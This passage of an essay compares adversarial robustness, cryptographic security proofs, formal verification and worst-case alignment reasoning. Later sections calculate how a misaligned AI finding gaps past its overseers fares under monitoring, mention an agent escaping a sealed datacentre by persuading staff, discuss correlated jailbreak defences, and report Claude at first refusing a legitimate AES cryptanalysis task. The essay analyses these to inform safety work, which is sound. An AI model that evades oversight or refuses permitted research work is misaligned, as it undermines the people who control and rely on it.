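4. **Check that the attack works.** With no limit on changes, it should succeed every time. If random guessing or an attacker with less information does better, the attack is at fault.
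5. **Count the worst result for each image.** Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the images. Accuracy is 50% under either one, but an attacker who can try both breaks everything.
6. **Report the cost.** Readers need the accuracy on unaltered inputs to judge whether the defence is worth having.
7. **Publish the code and the trained network.** When Athalye and colleagues tested the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating the rebuilt versions.

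Carlini and colleagues also published a much longer checklist and asked people not to follow it mechanically. They thought a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item, and they noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, did not satisfy them all.

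## How does cryptography judge a scheme that has survived the known attacks?

Cryptographers have been breaking each other's designs in public for much longer than machine-learning researchers have. They still can't prove outright that the schemes protecting everyday internet traffic are secure, so they have developed ways to decide how much to trust a scheme that nobody has broken. Most of these methods depend on agreeing in advance what counts as a break.

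### Turning a fear into a game

In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares his method to the early days of modern cryptography, which he sums up as "Tell a story about how someone learns something about your secret". These stories gradually became definitions. The best known is *semantic security*, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the early 1980s.

Suppose a broker receives one encrypted word a day, either "buy" or "sell". The client uses the broker's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message but doesn't help them decrypt one. If the same word always produces the same encrypted text, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words herself and see which one matches. She hasn't found the secret key or reversed the encryption, but she has learned everything that matters. Goldwasser and Micali therefore asked for more than a safe key. Anything an eavesdropper can efficiently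 work out about a message from its encrypted form, she should be able to work out almost as well without it. They showed that a scheme meets this standard if no efficient attacker can win the following game:

1. The defender draws a random key and publishes the public half.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The defender flips a coin and encrypts one of them.
4. The attacker guesses which one it was.

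The attacker's *advantage* is how far her chance of guessing correctly exceeds one half. A scheme passes if the advantage is negligible for every attacker with feasible computing power. The broker's scheme fails because the attacker is always right. A passing scheme has to mix fresh randomness into each message, so that the same word looks different every time.

This standard combines a worst-case test with an average-case one:

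for every efficient attacker A, the average over keys k of P(A wins against k) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is negligible. The attacker may use any efficient method, including one that nobody has thought of yet. But if one key in 2^100 were trivially easy to break, the scheme would still pass, because the defender would almost certainly never draw that key. As in smoothed analysis, the order matters. The attacker has to commit to a method before the defender draws the key. Otherwise no scheme could pass, since for every key there is some possible attacker who happens to have it written down. The average is safe to rely on because the defender controls the draw and keeps the result secret.

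### Borrowing difficulty from another problem

Cryptographers can't test a scheme against every efficient attacker, so they look for a *reduction*, a proof that breaking the scheme would also solve a problem believed to be hard.

Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 has a particularly simple security proof. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Suppose someone builds a machine that reverses this step, and N is 77. A user picks 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the machine the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine receives only the remainder, so its answer doesn't depend on which of the four the user picked. If it answers 45, the user subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. An answer of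 32 also reveals a factor, but 10 and 67 don't. Each attempt therefore works half the time, and twenty attempts all fail only about once in a million. So anyone who can break the scheme can factor N.

The same proof contains an attack. If the owner of the key will decrypt numbers on request, the attacker can use the owner in place of the machine and get the factors. Cryptographers now usually test schemes against a stronger attacker, who may ask for the decryption of anything except the challenge itself. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were giving attackers similar help by reporting whether a message was badly formatted. About a million such reports were enough to decrypt a recorded session.

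A reduction to factoring also leaves open whether the numbers people generate are among the hard ones to factor. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai closed this gap for a problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a short step between a lattice's points seems very hard when the lattice is described by long steps. Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances of one such problem can find fairly short steps in *every* lattice of a related size. Roughly, the proof picks many points from an arbitrary lattice and adds enough random noise to each to hide the lattice's particular structure. This produces a random instance of the problem. Its solution shows how to combine the points so that they nearly cancel, leaving a short step in the original lattice.

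Ajtai's theorem doesn't prove that any lattice is hard, though. It shows that random ones are hard if the worst ones are.

### Can a proof mislead?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that such proofs often guarantee less than people think. A proof covers only the attackers in its model, so it doesn't rule out an attack by someone who times a chip's calculations unless the model allows for that. Proofs can also be wrong. People relied for years on a proof for a widely used method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, until Victor Shoup found a gap in it in 2001. Others repaired the proof for RSA, but with a weaker bound.

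They also complained about weak bounds. For one well-known way of signing messages with RSA, the original reduction loses a factor equal to the number of times the attacker can compute a certain function, perhaps 2^60. If breaking RSA takes 2^80 operations, the proof guarantees only that forging a signature takes at least 2^20, or about a million, which is no protection. Nobody knows how to forge a signature in anywhere near so few operations. But confidence in the scheme then comes from the failure to find such an attack, and people who choose key sizes as if the reduction lost nothing are relying on something the proof doesn't establish.

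Oded Goldreich replied sharply in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), defending rigorous definitions and proofs. Supporters of provable security generally accept that people misread particular theorems, but they don't think this counts against proofs. A reduction moves the argument from a complicated scheme to a definition and a simpler problem, both of which people can attack directly. If the bound is loose, designers can use larger keys or look for a tighter proof.

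The two sides also disagreed about a contrived counterexample. Many proofs treat a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, as if it were a perfectly random table. In 1998 Goldreich and two colleagues constructed a scheme that is secure under this idealisation but insecure with every real hash function. Goldreich concluded that such a proof isn't evidence of security, though it may be a useful sanity check. Koblitz and Menezes concluded nearly the opposite. They argued that if leading experts tried to discredit the idealisation and could only produce something so artificial, perhaps there was little to worry about. Cryptographers have continued to use the idealisation, but even with exact definitions they haven't agreed on how much one strange counterexample should count.

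### How much of a cipher has fallen?

The ciphers that encrypt most data have no security reduction. AES, the most widely used, applies the same scrambling operation ten times when it uses a 128-bit key. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green (2026) compares designing such ciphers to a farmer dragging a tractor into quicksand and then covering it in cement. People trust AES because it has withstood attack since 2001.

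Researchers measure how far to trust an unbroken scheme by attacking weaker versions with fewer rounds, which tells them more than whether the full scheme is broken. The rounds that the best attack cannot reach are the scheme's *security margin*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports several such reduced-round attacks by an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview.

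| Cipher | Rounds in full | Rounds attacked | Can anyone run the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | No |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | Yes, in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | Yes |

The attack on AES is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind, but other attacks had already reached seven rounds, so the margin is still three rounds. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses, which would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe at a billion messages a second. The improvement for LEA was far larger, although the number of rounds attacked stayed the same. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, and the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages. The number of rounds is therefore only a rough measure, and cryptographers also report the time and data an attack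 requires.

Cryptographers can use estimates of how much work an attack needs to replace a scheme before anyone does any damage. SHA-1 is a hash function that people once used to sign documents and website certificates. Its safety depended on nobody being able to find a *collision*, two files with the same hash, because a forger could get a signature on one file and attach it to the other. Finding a collision by trying random inputs should take about 2^80 operations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described an attack that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many to run. The following year, the US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to plan to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010, and it later extended the deadline to 2013. Researchers produced the first collision in February 2017, twelve years after Wang's attack and only weeks after major browsers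 had stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates.

Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* that NIST also plans to retire older encryption faster because AI is making analysis more powerful, and that the US government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030.

### Two schemes that passed years of review

Much of that schedule concerns replacing RSA and similar schemes, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST has spent almost a decade choosing successors in public. According to its head of post-quantum work, NIST has removed at least one candidate in every round of evaluation because of newly discovered flaws.

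SIKE, which lasted longer than most schemes, grew out of a 2011 proposal in which two people agree on a secret by following hidden paths between mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Finding the path between two given curves seems hard in general. But to finish the exchange, the two people also had to publish where their paths sent certain points. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that this extra information broke some unusual variants, though not SIKE. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had moved SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the same information and a theorem from 1997 to recover the key for SIKE's smallest proposed size. The attack took about an hour on one processor core.

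SIKE had a reduction too. Castryck and Decru broke the scheme by solving the problem that the reduction assumed to be hard, so the reduction itself still holds. That problem resembled the general problem of finding paths between curves, but it gave the attacker extra information. Larger keys wouldn't have helped, because the attack's running time grows too slowly with key size. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but combined it with an established scheme, so an attacker would have needed to break both.

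HAWK, a digital signature scheme, failed less completely. Its designers relied on the difficulty of recognising that two differently described lattices are the same. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice, but nobody knew whether that was feasible. This was a counterexample with one unproven assumption, and HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years without anyone settling the question. In work that Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. It worked with one researcher, who wasn't a lattice expert, and the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

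The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the small HAWK-256, which the designers provided as a challenge rather than for real use, the expected work fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger sizes remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key length would have restored the original security, but it would also have removed most of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. In Christiano's terms, the repaired scheme would have been safe but uncompetitive. The designers withdrew HAWK within a week.

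Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, calls the discovery encouraging because the evaluation worked. That's fair, since nobody had deployed HAWK, but the discovery also makes two years of review look less reassuring. Cryptography Engineering points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, just a more thorough use of familiar tools. Green thinks too few people have ever studied such problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Failed attempts are also weak evidence if the people or models making them gave up early. In the successful run, one of the two AI workers looking at the key idea rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. When researchers asked Claude to attack AES, it initially refused because it said nobody could improve on the existing attacks.

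### Attacks at impossible sizes

Three months later an assumption fell that many more theorems depended on. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. ETH says that there is some constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that takes roughly

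2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant C. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so no constant c works. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which a Claude model found.

The fraction shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.84 when n is a trillion. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility until the number of variables or clauses reaches 2^131,071. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

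Many researchers had used ETH, or a stronger version called SETH, which is also false if ETH is, to argue that other problems were hard. For example, they had shown that if ETH is true, finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people takes exponential time. That theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to think the problem is hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation doesn't show the problem is easy either. The new algorithm also offers nothing new for some other famous problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a set of cities, and P versus NP remains open.

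Mainstream cryptography loses very little. RSA never depended on ETH, and researchers have long known ways to factor numbers in less than exponential time. ETH was also a claim about the hardest instances of 3-SAT, whereas a cipher needs random keys to be hard to guess. Writing the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem adds thousands of variables, and at that size the new algorithm would just try every setting of them. Some experimental schemes that relied on SETH for their difficulty do lose their justification.

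Still, experts had expected the assumption to last. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them in the near future. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes an older draft on why people believe such conjectures, which lists the many failed attempts to refute them as worth noting, though not as mathematical evidence.

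A month after the refutation, Anthropic released a result closer to deployed systems. NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Theorems like Ajtai's exist for such lattices, but they tie security only to the hardest lattices with the same structure, and that structure may be a weakness. Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure to solve some of the related problems much faster than expected as the lattices grow.

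In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), 21 cryptographers assessed the algorithm. Against the standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already need far too much to carry out. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). The attack gains its advantage as the blocks grow, but the standards reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of a fixed size.

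The cryptographers expect others to improve the attack. They recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that can quickly switch schemes. They also recommended continuing to move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older schemes. A strict worst-case test would have rejected both the old and new schemes, so it wouldn't help someone who has to use one of them.

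### What alignment researchers can borrow

The habit of calculating where an attack starts to matter would transfer well to alignment. The ELK contest gave no extra credit to a penalty that failed only with a much larger predictor. A cryptographer would have asked how large the predictor had to be, how that compared with the systems people were about to build, and how fast the gap was closing. Alignment researchers could also attack weakened versions of a method, as cryptographers do with reduced-round ciphers, and set a date for retiring the method when the attacks improve. However, designers can weaken a cipher in steps by removing rounds, while it is much less clear how to order models so that success on one predicts success on the next.

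Cryptography's agreed definitions of a successful attack are harder for alignment researchers to borrow. Christiano acknowledges that theorists can write out every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm fails, while nobody can specify a story about the world completely. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree. The difference still affects how people settle arguments. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES attack requires too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Most hard counterexamples in alignment are more like the AES attack, but there is no exact definition of success to check them against.

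Cryptographers can also recover from being wrong about a scheme if they find out before anyone uses it, or can replace it afterwards. Replacing it doesn't always help, because new software can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Johnson reports that US officials have warned for years about foreign intelligence agencies storing encrypted data to decrypt later. An AI system that resisted correction would be even harder to replace than a cryptographic scheme. Companies also tend to release models within months of training them, so outsiders don't get years to attack a method on the system it is meant to control.

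The secret key may be the hardest part of cryptography to imitate in alignment. A cryptographer can publish the whole design because the attacker can't see or influence the key. If the possible attacker is the model itself, developers have no obvious equivalent. They can hide some of their tests from it, but the model may learn to recognise them, and the training that is supposed to make it safe also determines what it learns.

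## What does a partial proof about software establish?

Cryptographers usually can't prove a scheme secure without assuming that some problem is hard. Programmers can sometimes prove things about a program without that kind of assumption, by reasoning directly about what its code does. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that, under stated assumptions, a program meets its specification on every input. The *specification* states precisely what the program must do.

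Testing covers only the inputs someone tries. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. A proof can cover every input at once, much as a proof about triangles covers every triangle.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people shouldn't put much trust in proofs about software. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read, discuss and reuse its proof, and nobody would do that for a long, dull proof about an ordinary program. Today a *proof assistant* such as Rocq or Lean checks every step instead. Martin Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that this also makes it safe to let AI write the proofs. It doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because a small, well-checked program rejects any invalid proof. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against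 Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding, partly because people no longer fully understand the programs that AI agents write for them.

A proof assistant can't check whether the specification describes what the program should do. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged both times would also satisfy this theorem. Lean-zip does compress data, but this theorem alone doesn't prove that.

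### Building a program from its failures

Computers can also use counterexamples to find a correct program in the first place. This is called *counterexample-guided refinement*.

Suppose a hotel's booking program orders taxis for groups of n guests. Each taxi seats four, and the program should order the fewest taxis that seat everyone. The programmer decides to add some number c to n, divide by four and drop the remainder, but doesn't know which c from 0 to 7 is right. The search works as follows:

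1. Propose a c that works for every group size on a list, which starts empty.
2. Search all group sizes for one where this c fails.
3. If the failure could really happen, add that group size to the list and go back to step 1.
4. If it couldn't, exclude the impossible group sizes and repeat step 2.
5. If the search finds no failure, stop.

| c | Group size where it fails | What goes wrong | Values of c still possible |
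| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | No taxi | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 3 | Two taxis instead of one | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | Two taxis instead of one | 3 |
| 3 | 253 | No taxi | 3, if such groups never come |

The last failure occurs because the program stores numbers in 8 bits, so the largest it can hold is 255. Adding 3 to 253 gives 256, which wraps round to 0. If the hotel never takes groups of more than 100, this counterexample is *spurious*. The computer excludes the larger groups, searches again and finds no more counterexamples. Verification tools often produce spurious counterexamples because they search a simplified model of the program, which can do things that the real program can't.

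The aim is to find a value of c that makes the program order the right number of taxis for every n. Searching for c and checking every n at the same time can be difficult, but each step of the method looks for only a c or an n while holding the other fixed. Each genuine counterexample rules out at least the current c, so there can be at most eight proposals. The first counterexample ruled out four values.

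The game between builder and breaker in the ELK contest has the same structure, with a proposal in place of c and a story about the world in place of n. But when the computer finds no failing group size, there isn't one, because it has covered them all. When the breaker can't think of a failure, a cleverer breaker still might. The game also has no guarantee of ending, since neither the proposals nor the stories run out. (Software tools don't always have these advantages either. No algorithm can settle every question about every program, so the tools either restrict the problem or sometimes give up.)

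Discarding a counterexample is also riskier in the informal game. The hotel can look up its largest booking, but the contest's judges had to rely on argument to decide whether a story was possible. Even a correct decision to discard a counterexample rests on an assumption that may later become false. If the hotel opens a conference centre and 253 people arrive, the program will order no taxis.

### Bugs around the proof

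A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, so a mistake in the compiler can break a program whose source code is correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently mistranslated valid programs.

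CompCert is a compiler whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. In one case it produced code that treated −1 as larger than 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which first reads the source code and which the developers hadn't verified. Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a certain number. Another program happened to catch the oversized numbers before they did any damage.

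Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster, though they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could find no mistranslations in its development version.

Testing had improved the ordinary compilers too. On a million random programs, the mistranslation rate of LLVM, a widely used compiler, fell from 0.03% in one version to 0.0002% in the next as its developers fixed the reported bugs. On average, LLVM was getting close to CompCert. But LLVM's rate applies only to the kind of programs the tool generated, which contained no text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves. CompCert's proof covers every kind of program its developers included in it, however rarely people write that kind.

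*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found across three verified systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
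| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing in the specification stopped a request from taking effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules that keep the servers in agreement, and they are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors. They also reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many protocol errors there. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the one for CompCert.

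The test of lean-zip gave a similar result in 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, which would have revealed that the code was verified, and then had an AI model attack it. After 105 million runs, the model had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was a crash in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and if n is 2^64 − 1 the sum wraps round to 23, the same kind of error as the taxi bug. The program then tries to write far more data than the space can hold, and a 156-byte file is enough to trigger this. Everyone who had proved something about a Lean program had assumed that the runtime was free of such mistakes.

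### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, a proof took too much work for most software projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that its model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

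The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into specifications. Each specification requires a program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, too many for fuzzing to cover. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them.

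OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. While trying to write the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files. Claude patched bugs along the way, so some proofs apply only to the patched versions.

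The proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But the programs were compiled for RISC-V processors, and most laptops and phones use other kinds. The proofs don't cover versions of the library compiled for those processors, although the bug fixes still help. The proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a system that behaves like the researchers' model of Linux. Even a program that never crashes can still be wrong. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would meet this specification.

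Stronger specifications are harder to get right. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements all turned out to be known edge cases. The researchers had to rely on testing because nobody has written a formal description of the standard interpreter, and without one, no proof can show that the description they used matches it.

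### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this standard to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to provide a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

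They note that regulators already hold critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. They therefore argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, as Christiano did.

An insulin pump shows how such a guarantee might work. The world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification would give a safe range. Suppose the verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of leaving that range is at most ε. If the chance that the model is wrong about this patient is δ, then

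probability of harm ≤ ε + δ,

because harm must occur either while the model is right or while it is wrong. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the overall bound is still about 1%. Improving the proof any further would be pointless until someone improves the model.

Critics think that for a general-purpose AI, δ would be too large or impossible to estimate. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for deriving what will happen, and nobody could measure the world precisely enough to apply such rules anyway. In a talk for FAR.AI, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology well enough would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on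 AI safety. Building only such tools instead of generally capable AI would also be uncompetitive, which is Christiano's objection to safe but weak methods.

The other part of the objection is that nobody can write down what counts as harm. In the ELK vault, a developer could perhaps prove that the camera will always show the diamond, but a false picture would meet that specification too. To specify that the diamond is really in the room, the developer would need something like a solution to ELK.

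Supporters reply that past experience with formal methods is a poor guide, because AI will make proofs far easier to produce and will create much more powerful attackers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that some research paths could plausibly produce such guarantees at a competitive cost. A world model needn't be complete. The pump's model could allow for a wide range of patients, and the verifier could require safety for all of them. But if the model allows for too much, no one can prove any action safe, even doing nothing.

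Supporters have been right that proofs would become easier to produce, at least for software. But the progress has been on the verifier, while critics objected mainly to the world model and the specification. Neither was difficult for the libraries, because people largely agree on what a crash is, and a model of a processor and an operating system is enough to predict one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar shift in ordinary software, where the bottleneck moves to choosing specifications, models and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

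Proofs could still help with narrower parts of AI safety. For example, a company could verify the software that confines an AI agent to a sealed datacentre. This would rule out escapes through certain kinds of bug, but the agent could still persuade an employee to let it out, because the proof covers only the software.

### Knowing where the proof stops

A partial proof is most useful when its authors state what they proved, about which version of the program, and under which assumptions. Users then know what remains unproved and can focus their testing there. Fonseca and colleagues used a set of tools that skips the verified code and tests only the components around it, typically a few hundred lines. The tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Anthropic and Theorem are publishing specifications for some programs that they couldn't prove safe, so others can see where the gaps are.

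A partial proof about software rules out every failure of a certain kind under the conditions it covers, including failures nobody has imagined. A certified radius does the same for an image classifier. A list of the counterexamples that an alignment proposal handles is a much weaker partial result, because it may give little idea of what happens in a case nobody has listed.

But people often leave the boundary out when they describe a proof. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technique but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A stated boundary can also be wrong, because people can list only the assumptions they have noticed. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a verification of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. The verification had established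 strong security properties for some parts and had known limitations, but reviewers later found further, unknown gaps.

Once someone has noticed an assumption, they can sometimes have the program check it. The taxi program could refuse any group of more than 100, so the conference guests would get an error message instead of waiting for taxis that don't come. An insulin pump could sound an alarm when a patient's blood sugar differs from the model's predictions. This works if the program can detect that an assumption is false before serious harm results. If an AI's developers have the wrong model of the world, the first sign may be the harm itself, or, as with the faked camera, there may be no sign at all.

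## When does partial robustness count as progress?

People who verify software can often say which failures their proof leaves open, but when an alignment proposal handles nine of its ten known counterexamples, it is much harder to say how much danger remains. The answer depends partly on why evaluators assumed the worst case.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for assuming that whatever can go wrong will. These reasons differ a great deal in what they imply about a partial fix, although one reader's review complained that the post mostly lists replies to people who call a scenario far-fetched and doesn't explain any deep differences between the reasons.

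| Reason for assuming the worst | What a partial fix is worth |
| --- | --- |
| Something is optimizing against you | Little, unless the remaining gaps are hard to find |
| Most of the available options are bad | Little, until bad options become uncommon |
| You want a solution that works in general | It works wherever the pessimistic assumption is false |
| You want to help in the worlds where you matter most | It depends on whether the fix works in those worlds |
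| Many unlikely failures add up | Each fix removes a small part of the risk |

### Nine gaps out of ten

Suppose training can go wrong in ten equally likely ways, with a total risk of 10%. If developers prevent nine of them, the risk falls to 1%. The tenth can still happen, but only by chance.

A misaligned AI looking for a way past its overseers is a different matter. If it finds each open gap with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one of n gaps is

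1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance of finding each gap | Ten gaps open | One gap open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 5% |

Closing nine of a proposal's ten gaps achieves very little against an AI that is good at finding gaps, because it will use the tenth. Shlegeris confused this case with training, which doesn't search for gaps. Closing some of the gaps can help in training, because a misaligned model that training never produces can't interfere with anything.

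An AI that finds each gap only 5% of the time is nearly as easy to guard against as bad luck, but only if it gets one try. With 45 independent tries, its chance of finding a single remaining gap rises from 5% to 90%. Now suppose developers catch half of the failed attempts and shut the AI down the first time they catch one. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%,

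however often it is willing to try. With all ten gaps open, the same calculation gives 57%. So closing nine gaps helps a lot if someone is watching for attempts on the tenth, and hardly at all against a patient AI that nobody is watching.

Partial fixes to training can also achieve little. If 99 of every 100 models that training might find are misaligned, and a fix rules out half of the bad ones, the chance of getting a good one rises only from 1% to about 2%. The fix would have to rule out 98 of the 99 to raise it to 50%. These figures also assume that training picks at random from the models that remain. If training rewards shortcuts, it will favour models that take them, even without an adversary.

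People looking for a general solution can learn from a partial result which of the problem's assumptions they must make false by other means. In Shlegeris's eavesdropper example, cryptographers who find no safe method at least learn that they have to keep the eavesdropper out.

To show how unlikely failures can add up, he imagines a terrorist joining the people who label an AI's training data. He doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%, and fixing half of them would reduce it to 4.9%. Under a worst-case test, none of this work would count as progress until someone had fixed the last scenario.

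### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often respond to a gap in one safeguard by adding another. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the same approach in nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation, where people compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

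Real safeguards don't seem to fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences that the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. If two safeguards each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation φ, both fail with probability

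p² + φ × p(1 − p).

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, 3.7% if the correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.30, and 7.8% if φ is 0.75. In the last case, the second safeguard stops less than a quarter of the failures that get past the first.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that the association arises because all the defences protect the same underlying model, but found that 71% of it came from how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model. This suggests that some requests are difficult for every defence, in which case adding more defences of similar strength will mostly block requests that the existing ones already block.

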